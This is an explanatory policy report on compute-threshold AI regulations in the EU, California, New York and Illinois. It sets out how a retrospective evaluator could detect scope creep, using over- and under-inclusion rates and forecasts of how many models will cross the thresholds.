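# Detecting Scope Creep in Compute-Based AI Rules: What a Retrospective Evaluator Should Measure

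## Compute rules and the job of a retrospective evaluator

Compute-based AI rules are laws and regulations under which the amount of computation used to train an AI model determines who must report, test or disclose. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have enacted such rules since 2024, and the United States had a federal one from October 2023 until January 2025. Supporters usually defend them as rules for the few companies that build frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Critics fear that the same rules will spread to everyone else. To check whether that has happened, an evaluator needs to know what the rules count, whom they cover and what legislators originally said about whom they would cover.

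### What the rules count

Training a model means running large amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies.

FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. A law journal article, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, likens total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP per second its speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use the A100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, as an example. It performs at most 312 trillion operations a second, so one chip running at that speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20. At that speed, reaching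 the numbers in the statutes within ten weeks would take about 53 chips for 10^23 FLOP, 5,300 for 10^25 and 53,000 for 10^26. Real runs need more chips because no chip works at its peak speed all the time, though newer chips are several times faster.

A developer can also estimate the total from the design of the model. For a standard language model, a common approximation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with one billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would need roughly 10^23 FLOP. With the same data, a model with 100 billion parameters would need roughly 10^25 FLOP, and one with a trillion would need roughly 10^26. The developer chooses both quantities before training starts, so the estimate can be made by then.

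There is no agreed standard for which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial run, because the evidence linking compute to performance concerns pre-training, later fine-tuning usually adds only about 1%, and downstream developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly. The 1% figure dates from before developers began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning. By contrast, the EU's AI Act counts all activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, including the generation of synthetic training data, and the state laws count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. Public estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run, so a reviewer may find a model listed just under a threshold in a public database when it exceeds that threshold under the law.

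### Why lawmakers chose compute as a first filter

The case for compute rules starts from scaling laws, the empirical finding that a model's prediction errors fall fairly regularly as training compute grows. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. The law journal article gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Its developers saw almost no skill at arithmetic in small versions, then a sudden jump at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Still, more compute has generally meant a more capable model, and Heim and Koessler argue that more capable models carry higher stakes because people can misuse them for more things and more people rely on them.

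The rest of their case is about administration. Compute is easy to calculate. A developer can estimate it before training, and a regulator can check it afterwards with the company that supplied the chips, without seeing the model's design. Evading the threshold is hard because a developer who cuts compute to stay under it will usually end up with a weaker model. The cost of compute is roughly proportional to the amount used, so a high threshold excludes developers who could not afford to cross it. Before a model exists, a regulator cannot test it or count its users, although capability tests, risk estimates and user numbers are all closer to what a legislator cares about.

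Heim and Koessler therefore conclude only that compute should serve as an "initial filter". Crossing the threshold should lead to notification and closer scrutiny, and the results of that scrutiny should decide which safeguards the developer needs. They wrote partly in reply to Hooker (2024), who doubted that compute tracks risk and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. They concede that compute is a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, and that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. They still defend using it because no other measure is available so early and so cheaply.

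That defence works well for a duty to notify. It weakens as legislators attach more expensive duties to the same threshold, so a reviewer should look at what the threshold triggers as well as where it is set. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), the expert study that preceded California's law, describes thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary tools" and calls for ways to change the metric itself as well as its value.

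### The legal tests

The table gives the main tests as they stood on December 5, 2026.

| Regime | Legal test | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | More than 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption of systemic risk | Duties since August 2, 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10^23 FLOP, plus the ability to generate language, or images or video from text (indicative only) | Same dates |
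| US Executive Order 14110 | Models: more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data. Clusters: capacity of 10^20 operations per second in one data centre, with fast networking | President Biden signed it in October 2023; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties if annual revenue also exceeds $500 million | In force since January 1, 2026 |
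| New York, RAISE Act | Same two tests as California | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Same two tests as California | Takes effect January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |

Neither European threshold is absolute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP may argue that it lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission may designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

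The lower line comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which do not bind providers. The Commission picked 10^23 FLOP as typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large training set. A model that only transcribes speech is not covered even at 10^24 FLOP, because it cannot do a wide range of tasks. The draft had proposed 10^22, as the law firm comparison in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) shows, so the first recorded change to this line narrowed the rule. The Commission explained that its examples below 10^23 were research models from academic and non-profit groups, which it thought unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

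In the United States, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), known as SB 53, set the pattern for compute rules. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has begun training one and intends to use that much. The definition does not depend on revenue, so even a small company above the threshold must publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. Only "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million, must also publish and follow a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use.

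The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect, repeats these definitions almost word for word. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the rewrite on March 27, 2026, and the New York State Senate's statute page, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), confirms that the law takes effect in January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same two tests. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the governor signed the act on July 6, 2026. It was the first state law to require yearly outside audits.

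Law firms disagree about how to describe the three state laws as a group. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard. The second description fits better for counting who falls under the rules, because one list of developers will mostly work for all three states, but the first fits better for measuring costs, because the duties differ.

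Over the past year, federal attempts to override state AI laws have consisted of an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. Congress could still pass one. The FRONTIER Act, a pending House bill, would bar new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A November outline from one of the bill's two sponsors would let more protective state laws stand.

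### Duties on developers and duties on cloud providers

The EU Act and the three state laws place their compute-triggered duties on developers, who report on their own models. Executive Order 14110 also required anyone who acquired or possessed a computing cluster above the threshold in the table to report its location and capacity. Heim and Koessler note that this test concerns mere possession of the machines, which the owner might use only to run models and never to train one. The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained certain large models on their hardware. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required cluster operators to collect identifying information from customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model.

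Developers report on themselves, but cloud providers report on their customers, and to find the few who cross the compute threshold they have to keep records on many who never will. Those records can remain after the reason for collecting them is gone. With the order revoked and SB 1047 vetoed, this mostly matters for future proposals, but a reviewer should treat a new duty on cloud providers as a larger change than one would expect from the compute threshold alone.

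### The promise of narrow coverage

An evaluator can measure scope creep only if someone said in advance how far the rule was meant to reach. In its findings on SB 53, the California Legislature called for legislation that tracks the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* similarly argues that thresholds let regulators target dangerous systems "without burdening small companies, academic institutions, and individual researchers".

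California's legislators also wrote in their findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". They expected a wider rule to come through another act. The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) tells businesses that the definitions "will likely expand over time", although the statute only requires a state department to review them each year and recommend updates.

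The promise is less clear elsewhere. New York's findings follow California's closely, sometimes word for word, but lack the sentence about smaller companies. A reviewer there would have to infer the intended reach from the 10^26 and $500 million tests. In Europe, only the upper tier comes with anything like a promise to stay narrow, because the European Commission describes systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models. The upper tier already held 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers by June 2025, according to a count by the research group Epoch AI that Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining frontier model*. The 10^23 tier is broad by design, so a long list of companies in it would not be evidence of creep.

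### What a retrospective evaluator does

A retrospective evaluator is a body that examines a rule already in force to see what it has done and whom it has reached. A state auditor, a legislature's research office, or a university group under contract could do this. The law already requires some of this work. The New York office that implements the RAISE Act must report every year from 2028, and the Illinois emergency management agency must do so from 2029, with each including any updates to the law that it recommends. Both agencies would be reviewing schemes they help to run, so there is good reason for someone else to review them as well.

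The evaluator first records the rule's purpose, expected coverage, permitted data uses and expected costs as they stood when legislators adopted it. If the record of this baseline is incomplete, the evaluator has to reconstruct it from hearings, impact assessments and the text, and should say so. The evaluator then collects the same facts for a later date and explains the differences. Some will come from a decision made openly, others from cheaper chips or an agency's reading of a definition. The evaluator also has to check for the opposite failure, in which a rule misses developers it was meant to cover. There is little to evaluate yet, since California's law has been in force for less than a year and two of the others have not taken effect, so this is a good time to write the baselines down.

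Four indicators guide the comparison. The number and type of covered entities, meaning the people and companies with at least one duty under the rule, shows whether the rule still reaches the group that legislators had in mind. Threshold distance is the number of factors of ten between the compute threshold and the largest known training run, and it shows how far a fixed threshold has fallen behind the frontier. Secondary use is any use of information for a purpose other than the one for which the government or a provider collected it. The cost of compliance for small developers, including legal fees for those that turn out to have no duties, shows whether the burden has reached companies that the rule was supposed to spare.

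## What counts as scope creep

Scope creep occurs when a compute rule's reach grows beyond its stated purpose without an open decision to change that purpose. A rule that was broad from the start does not qualify, however burdensome it is, because its reach has not grown. Nor does a rule that covers more companies only because more companies now do what legislators were worried about. If a legislature debates and passes a wider rule, that is an expansion rather than scope creep, because the decision was open and opponents can hold the legislators responsible.

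The vocabulary came into regulation from project management and the military. Clive Jones's *Regulatory Creep* (Risk&Regulation, 2004) dates the phrase "regulatory creep" to the United States in the mid to late 1990s. Jones found that members of the public might use it for any new regulation, while specialists meant enforcement that departs from what the legislature intended. The Better Regulation Task Force, a British advisory body, was studying the subject that year. Its working definition, given in Hansard (2004), the record of Parliament, was regulation, or compliance with it, that goes "beyond the original source of authority or intention". The task force later broadened this to cover regulation that officials develop or enforce without enough transparency and against its principles of good regulation. That definition is so broad that creep nearly means bad regulation, and nobody could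 measure it. The working definition is more useful, but it leaves out how the rule grew.

### Function creep

The best-analysed concept related to scope creep is function creep, the expansion of a technical system beyond its original purposes. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, observed that hundreds of publications a year used the term but that nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. Koops defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". The proper activity is what the system is supposed to do. The change is transformative because the system ends up doing a different kind of thing, and imperceptible because each step seems to continue what the system already does. It is contestable because people have not yet had the debate that such a large change calls for.

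This is also how Koops separates function creep from innovation, which constantly changes what systems do. In an earlier draft, Koops located the difference in acknowledgement, saying that people worry both about the change and about the failure to admit that it is a transformation. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) summarises the concept as gradual expansion beyond a mandate "without an explicit decision", which makes the process hard to detect or control. The definition of scope creep used here includes the same condition.

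Function creep is growth in how a data system is used, while scope creep is growth in what a rule covers. Suppose a government builds a register of large computing clusters to enforce a compute threshold, and another agency starts using it to investigate unrelated matters. That is function creep, even if the threshold still covers the same ten companies. If the threshold instead came to cover sixty companies while officials used every report as planned, that would be scope creep. A reviewer of a compute rule needs to look for both, so this report treats reuse of data as one way a rule's reach can grow.

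Laws can undergo scope creep, as databases can. Congress passed the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to deal with hacking. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), its ambiguous wording let prosecutors and civil litigants use it for purposes far from the original one, and employers invoked it against disloyal employees. Courts have only recently returned to a narrower reading.

### Expansion and adaptation

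California's data breach law, by contrast, has expanded through open amendment. Bommasani and colleagues note that legislators have amended it several times to cover more kinds of information as evidence of new threats appeared. Anyone can look up when each change was made and who voted for it. SB 53's findings likewise leave any extension to smaller companies to "additional legislation".

Adaptation is a change that keeps a rule true to its purpose. It is harder to recognise because the right direction of change depends on that purpose. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a dangerous ability to a tenth, a rule meant to cover models with that ability would have to lower its threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP to keep covering them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) make this point about international agreements in *How to Catch a GPU*, where they expect thresholds to fall over time.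 But a rule meant to cover only the few most advanced developers would have to raise its threshold as those developers train on more compute and others pass the old one. Lowering the threshold of that rule could be scope creep.

Legislators can also plan for growth. For incident reporting, Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow definition of what developers must report, then reviewing the reports periodically to decide whether to widen it. If the original record sets out a plan like this, an evaluator should treat growth that follows it as expected.

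### Four dimensions of reach

A rule's reach has four dimensions, and each can grow without the others:

- **Persons:** the developers, cloud companies or others who have at least one duty.
- **Activities:** what brings the duty into play, such as training a model, fine-tuning it, running it for users or owning a large cluster.
- **Purposes:** what officials use the rule, and the information it produces, to achieve.
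- **Burdens:** what the duties demand. A notification costs much less than a yearly outside audit.

Persons and activities correspond to what lawyers call personal and material scope. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) lists these alongside territorial scope (where a rule applies) and temporal scope (when it applies). A rule that expands its territory will usually cover new persons, because it begins to reach foreign developers. The lawyers' list omits purposes and burdens because they concern what happens to people once a rule covers them.

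A rule's burdens can grow even if its coverage doesn't. Illinois, for example, adopted California's coverage tests but added yearly audits. Illinois did this by statute, so it isn't scope creep, but an agency could increase burdens on a smaller scale by asking for longer and longer reports under an unchanged provision.

The balance between a scheme's functions can also shift. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* mainly argues that, in systems that both support and control people, the balance between the two can change while the institution's purpose stays the same. An incident-reporting scheme could similarly drift from helping developers learn from one another's mistakes to building cases against them. The number of covered companies would not change, so the evaluator would need to check whether the questions had changed and whether companies now had lawyers answer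 them.

### The two error rates

For persons, the definition can be written as arithmetic. Let C be the set of developers the rule covers, and P the set of developers within its purpose. C\P is the set of developers in C but not in P, and vertical bars denote the number of members in a set.

Over-inclusion rate = |C\P| / |C|

Under-inclusion rate = |P\C| / |P|

The over-inclusion rate is the share of covered developers who fall outside the rule's purpose. The under-inclusion rate is the share of developers within the purpose whom the rule misses. These rates equal one minus precision and one minus recall, respectively. Schuett calls a definition over-inclusive if it covers cases that don't need regulation given the rule's objective. He traces the objection to the principle of proportionality, which in EU law limits action to what its objectives require. The objection to under-inclusion is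 that it makes the rule less effective.

A hypothetical rule covers 10 developers when it is adopted, including all 9 at the frontier. Some years later, it covers 60, including 10 of the 12 then at the frontier.

| | At adoption | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covered developers (C) | 10 | 60 |
| Frontier developers (P) | 9 | 12 |
| Frontier developers covered | 9 | 10 |
| Covered developers outside the purpose | 1 | 50 |
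| Frontier developers missed | 0 | 2 |
| Over-inclusion rate | 1/10 = 10% | 50/60 = 83% |
| Under-inclusion rate | 0/9 = 0% | 2/12 = 17% |

A compute-based rule can easily become too broad and too narrow at once. For example, cheaper chips might carry 50 ordinary developers over the compute threshold while two developers reach the frontier from below it, perhaps by training more efficiently or by shifting compute from training to answering questions. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates the second method with a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass, but might take only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons at length.

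Changing the threshold cannot fix both errors. A lower threshold might cover the two missing frontier developers but would also cover more developers outside the frontier. A higher one would exclude some of those outsiders but might miss more frontier developers. The rule would need a different or additional test. Bommasani and colleagues warn against relying on general measures of company size, because small companies can build influential and risky models. They give the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example.

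An evaluator should report the counts next to the percentages, because the percentages leave out some information. Every developer has the same weight, so missing the leading laboratory counts no more than missing the twelfth. With only 12 developers in P, one company changes the under-inclusion rate by about 8 percentage points. The over-inclusion rate can also rise when the rule covers no new companies. If four of the original nine frontier developers fall behind and the rule still covers the same ten companies, the rate rises from 10% to 50%. That increase is a reason to reconsider who should be covered, but it does not mean that coverage has grown.

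### The argument for a finding of creep

Someone who concludes that a rule has crept is relying on four premises:

1. The rule had a purpose, and the evaluator knows what it was.
2. A fixed baseline records how far the rule was expected to reach.
3. The rule now reaches beyond that baseline and that purpose.
4. Nobody with the authority to change the purpose openly decided to do so.

The problem with the first is that legislators vote for the same text for different reasons, and words like "frontier" are vague. The compute threshold in the statute doesn't settle the purpose either, because, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, policymakers have used training compute as a proxy for some mixture of capability, potential for misuse and harm after release. The error rates therefore depend on P, which is itself in dispute. In the example, critics might read the purpose as covering the 12 frontier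 developers. Officials might read it as covering any developer whose models could contribute to a catastrophe, and count 40 of those, 38 of which the rule already covers. The same rule that looks badly targeted on the critics' reading then looks fairly good, with an over-inclusion rate of 22/60, or 37%, and an under-inclusion rate of 2/40, or 5%.

I think the evaluator can still address this by calculating the rates under each reading that the record at adoption supports, and reporting creep with confidence only if it appears under all of them. The evaluator should not give the same weight to a reading that officials first offer years later to explain why the rule covers so many people.

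A more political objection to the baseline is that dominant interests decide what counts as a system's purpose, and therefore what counts as a departure from it. Kornweitz argues this against Koops in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, a guest essay for the AI Now Institute. On this view, creep is normal in systems built for reuse, and calling it an exception favors whoever set the norm. For compute rules, the worry would be that if the largest developers help draw up the baseline, their expectations would be taken as everyone's. That could well happen, which is a good reason to record whose estimates went into the baseline and to ask small developers and civil society groups for theirs. It is a weaker argument against having a baseline at all, since without one the most influential people can redescribe the purpose whenever they like.

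The text at adoption is a better baseline than an earlier draft because it is what the legislature agreed to. The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted systems by their intended use, and lawmakers added the duties for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. An evaluator who used the draft as the baseline would count all of those duties as growth.

Companies do not always correctly identify the cause of growth. Jones retells a story from the head of a British business group about a factory owner who got contradictory orders from three inspectors over the height of a window, and thinks it has the marks of an urban myth. Jones also says that businesses mistake contract terms, voluntary codes and their own cautious risk managers' demands for law, and that consultants gain from exaggerating the danger. If a small developer writes a safety framework because a customer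 insists on one, the cost is real, but the developer has not joined C. An evaluator should be able to trace each new duty to a legal provision.

A rule can also reach too few developers. When companies judge for themselves whether a rule applies to them, many may decide that it does not. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier New York AI policy as a case where this threatened to leave a rule with little effect. The law can therefore cover many more developers than have reported, and anyone reporting on creep has to specify which group they counted.

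Delegation complicates the last premise. Legislatures often give agencies the power to adjust a threshold or designate extra companies, and an agency could reply that every adjustment rests on an open decision, namely the original vote. That reply works only for changes within the rule's purpose, because permission to maintain a rule does not include permission to turn it into another one. Openness is also partly a matter of degree, since a notice that almost nobody reads is technically public. A fair minimum would be a published decision in which the agency describes the change, acknowledges that it widens the rule and gives reasons. Kornweitz reports that Koops proposes a similar remedy for function creep, which is to assess the system regularly, discuss the effects, and argue why a change fits the system's purpose.

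Scope creep is not always bad. Jones objects that the term usually reflects only the view of the regulated companies. Formal responsibilities leave gaps, and a regulator may need to read its brief creatively to deal with a new problem. Such a reading can still count as creep, because a finding of creep establishes only that the legislature has not voted on the wider rule. The legislature may respond by voting to keep it.

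### A fixed line that the industry outgrows

Suppose a law's threshold stays at 10^26 operations while chips get cheaper, until 60 developers have crossed it. Nobody has amended or reinterpreted the law. One could say that this is not scope creep, because legislators chose a fixed number and knew that compute would get cheaper.

Under California's legislative record, it would count as scope creep if small developers behind the frontier drifted over the compute threshold. They fall outside the purpose the legislature recorded, and no one decided to cover them. The rule would apply to more developers through neglect. The revenue test softens the effect on these developers but does not remove them from the rule.

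Wider coverage may not be scope creep if the rule's purpose was to cover every model above some absolute level of danger. More models then pass that level each year, so P grows along with C, and legislators may have wanted the longer list of companies. Wider coverage also isn't scope creep if the legislature reviews it and votes to keep the threshold, but merely failing to act is not enough.

### An extension from training to inference

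Inference means running a trained model, as when a chatbot answers a question. Ansari finds that the thresholds in the EU Act and Executive Order 14110, and the UK's non-statutory code, place no obligation on inference. The case for regulating it is that a model's ability increasingly depends on what happens after training. Models do better when they reason for longer or make repeated attempts, developers embed them in software that gives them tools and memory, and small efficient models run on consumer hardware. Ansari examines 20 possible mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement, and finds that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use, but that none of the 20 is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

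An extension of this kind always adds activities, and it may also add persons, depending on the drafting. If the frontier developers already covered must also report very large inference runs, C stays the same. If the duty falls on whoever runs a model, it reaches cloud hosts and companies that build products on other people's models. Checking customers' identities also changes, because training clusters are rented by a few customers for long jobs, whereas inference arrives as a huge number of small requests, many generated by programs. Monitoring individual queries exposes what users ask, which reports on training runs do not.

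The extension is open expansion if a legislature enacts it, and adaptation if an agency uses an existing power to bring in developers who have reached the frontier through inference. In the worked example, adding only the two missing developers would cut the under-inclusion rate from 17% to zero. The extension is creep if the agency stretches the word "training" to cover ordinary hosting. This is easier than it sounds, because the EU Act already counts compute used to generate synthetic training data, which developers produce by running a model.

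A proposal can also cover inference from the start. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), for example, proposes caps of 10^27 FLOP on training and 10^20 FLOP per second on inference. The inference cap is about the peak speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and matches the computing-cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110, which triggered only a reporting requirement. The cap is far more severe than the order, but covering inference doesn't count as creep in the activities regulated, because it was part of the original proposal.

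### A treaty with a very low line

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The 10^22 threshold is one ten-thousandth of California's. The treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At roughly 10^15 operations a second each, they could reach 10^22 FLOP in a little over a week at full speed, but would need about two years to reach 10^24.

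The drafters deliberately set low thresholds. They argue that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and that a threshold set too high could be disastrous. When they wrote, models close to the frontier were only slightly above the ban threshold. For example, they estimated that DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. They also expect that by the time a treaty takes effect, better algorithms and data will let the same amount of compute produce a more capable model.

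The thresholds in other treaty proposals vary widely. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) finds that such proposals generally favour lower thresholds than national laws do, and cites figures from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set thresholds. Two of those four start licensing at 10^25 and ban training only above 10^27, which is higher than any threshold in the statutes. Particular drafters therefore chose low thresholds, which a treaty does not inherently require.

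The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would be very strict, but its strictness would not be scope creep. Its stated purpose is to keep anyone from approaching superintelligence while the safe limit is unknown, and that purpose covers even a university laboratory with 20 H100s, which is far from the frontier. An evaluator who used California's P would find a very high over-inclusion rate because they would be measuring the treaty against California's aims. Critics may be right that the threshold is disproportionate, but they would be objecting to the treaty's original terms.

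Creep could occur after the agreement is in force, since the draft allows later changes to the thresholds and restricts some AI research as well as training. A published decision to lower the ban's threshold because algorithms had improved would be adaptation, whereas quietly extending the research limits to work with no bearing on superintelligence or verification would be creep. Enforcement is another likely source of creep. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can mostly find sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them, but a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and looks unremarkable from outside. Inspectors looking for 17 chips would have to depend on sales records, informants and interviews, and would therefore gather information on many people who own no AI chips. The baseline for such a treaty would need to list the permitted search methods as well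 as the compute thresholds.

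## The number and type of covered entities

The most direct sign that a compute rule has expanded is a longer list of companies with duties under it. Compiling that list takes care because compute thresholds apply to models, while the duties fall on companies. One company may have eight models above the threshold, and another may take on duties by modifying a model that someone else trained.

### What to count

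Models are the easiest unit to count because public databases list them. The number of covered models is a good guide to a regulator's workload, since the European Commission has to handle a notification for each model above 10^25 FLOP. But it poorly reflects how many companies a rule reaches, because one company can have several covered models.

The developer is the natural unit for the persons dimension of reach, but the evaluator has to decide whether to count subsidiaries separately. Google and Google DeepMind would appear as two developers on a careless list, although one company owns both. SB 53 partly settles the question for California's $500 million revenue test by combining the revenue of a developer and its affiliates. Either choice can work if the evaluator makes the same one at both dates. Otherwise a merger will look like a reduction in the rule's reach, and a spin-off will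 look like an expansion.

An evaluator should count companies that modify other developers' models as a separate category, and do the same for cloud providers. A duty on large cloud providers would add few covered entities, since five companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The providers' customers would not be covered entities because they would have no duties, but an evaluator should still report how many of them the providers keep records on. That number could grow a hundredfold while the count of covered entities stayed at five.

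### How many models will cross the thresholds

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed fixed compute thresholds by the end of each year through 2028. They first estimate how fast the total compute available for AI will grow: 6.3 times a year based on past training runs, and 3.4 times a year based on a more detailed forecast of chip supply and spending. They give the second estimate three times the weight of the first, for a combined estimate of about 4.1 times a year. They then assume that developers use 40% of this compute to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

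The last step divides the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used about 90% of all training compute, and those 10 to 100 times smaller than the largest used about 9%. Kumar and Manning ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying inputs. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

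| By the end of | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 23 (18 to 27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

The additions rise every year. At the EU's 10^25 threshold, the median grows by 22 models in 2025, then 32, 40 and 48. At the 10^26 threshold in the state laws, it grows by 7, 17, 23 and 34. (A threshold that moved with the largest training run would catch a fairly steady number of new models each year.)

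The most important input for estimating the number of companies is the share of a year's training compute that goes to the largest model. Kumar and Manning let it vary between 5% and 50%. At most two developers could train a model that size in the same year if the share were 50%, and up to twenty could if it were 5%. The forecast therefore assumes a range of market concentration and does not predict how many companies there will be.

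As a check, they ran the model for 2020 to 2023 and found that every actual count fell inside its 90% interval. This offers limited reassurance, because they had built the model using data from the same years and some of the intervals were very wide. For AI models above 10^23 FLOP in 2023, the interval ran from 36 to 128, and the actual count was 54.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the training compute of each year's largest model from investment in the largest cluster, the computing power a dollar buys and the length of the training run. It then estimates the compute of smaller models from the historical distribution and from assumptions about how many models appear each year and how many come close to the largest.

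Epoch AI's median scenario has about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by the start of 2028 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 count is only 61 in a conservative scenario, where investment in the largest cluster stalls at $30 billion, and 528 in an aggressive scenario with a trillion-dollar cluster. These scenarios rest partly on judgement, since Epoch AI asked 13 of its staff for forecasts and cut its investment figures after calculating that the first versions would need an implausible amount of electricity.

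The two forecasts are close for the end of 2026, at 24 and about 30 models above 10^26, but further apart a year later, at 47 and 80. Their agreement for 2026 is weak evidence that either is right, because both use Epoch AI's database of notable models. A model enters that database only if it is highly cited, cost more than $1 million to train, has over a million monthly users, set a new standard of performance or has clear historical importance. Most models near the frontier qualify, but many smaller ones do not. Epoch AI warns that two or three orders of magnitude below the frontier, the true number of models could be four or more times its projection.

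### What the actual counts can confirm

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, a number already within Kumar and Manning's range for the end of that year. The list ends in mid-2025, so it cannot be used to test their forecast for 2026. For example, it lacks xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The only models on the list above 10^26 FLOP are xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, and Anthropic said in December 2026 that public estimates of its models' compute have typically been too high.

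Only 9 of the 33 estimates are labeled "high-precision", while 10 are "speculative". Where developers disclosed too little, Epoch AI often inferred a model's compute from its benchmark scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI also found 22 models that it thought were probably below the threshold but could not rule out. An evaluator who recorded 33 as the baseline without noting those 22 could later mistake better information for growth in the number of models above the threshold.

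The list and the projections also count models slightly differently. Epoch AI's projection counts a base model and everything built on it as one model, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count once. Its list includes OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 separately, although Epoch AI thinks they were probably built on another frontier model.

Far more models exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI knew of two such models in 2020, and developers released more than 40 in 2023 alone. By 2025 it had identified at least 201, with 126 more that might qualify, according to the technology news site The Stack. Epoch AI's projections paper gives the number "likely" above the threshold as at least 324, almost the sum of those two figures. The difference between 201 and 324 probably reflects different standards of certainty, and an evaluator should not read it as an increase in the number of models.

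### From models to companies

Three of the 12 developers accounted for 19 of the 33 models: OpenAI had eight, Google six and Anthropic five. Meta, Mistral, xAI, Inflection and the Chinese developer Zhipu had two each. Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei and the oil company Aramco had one each. A few months earlier, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gave a similar estimate of 11 providers above the threshold worldwide, when there were about 30 models.

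At the mid-2025 ratio of 2.75 models per developer, the median forecast of 165 models by the end of 2028 would mean about 60 developers, with a 90% interval of 37 to 111. These figures are rough because the ratio could change. If the leading companies keep releasing several large models a year, the ratio will rise and there will be fewer developers than that. Grok 4, for example, added a model to the total but no developer. The ratio will fall if cheaper compute lets many companies train one large model each.

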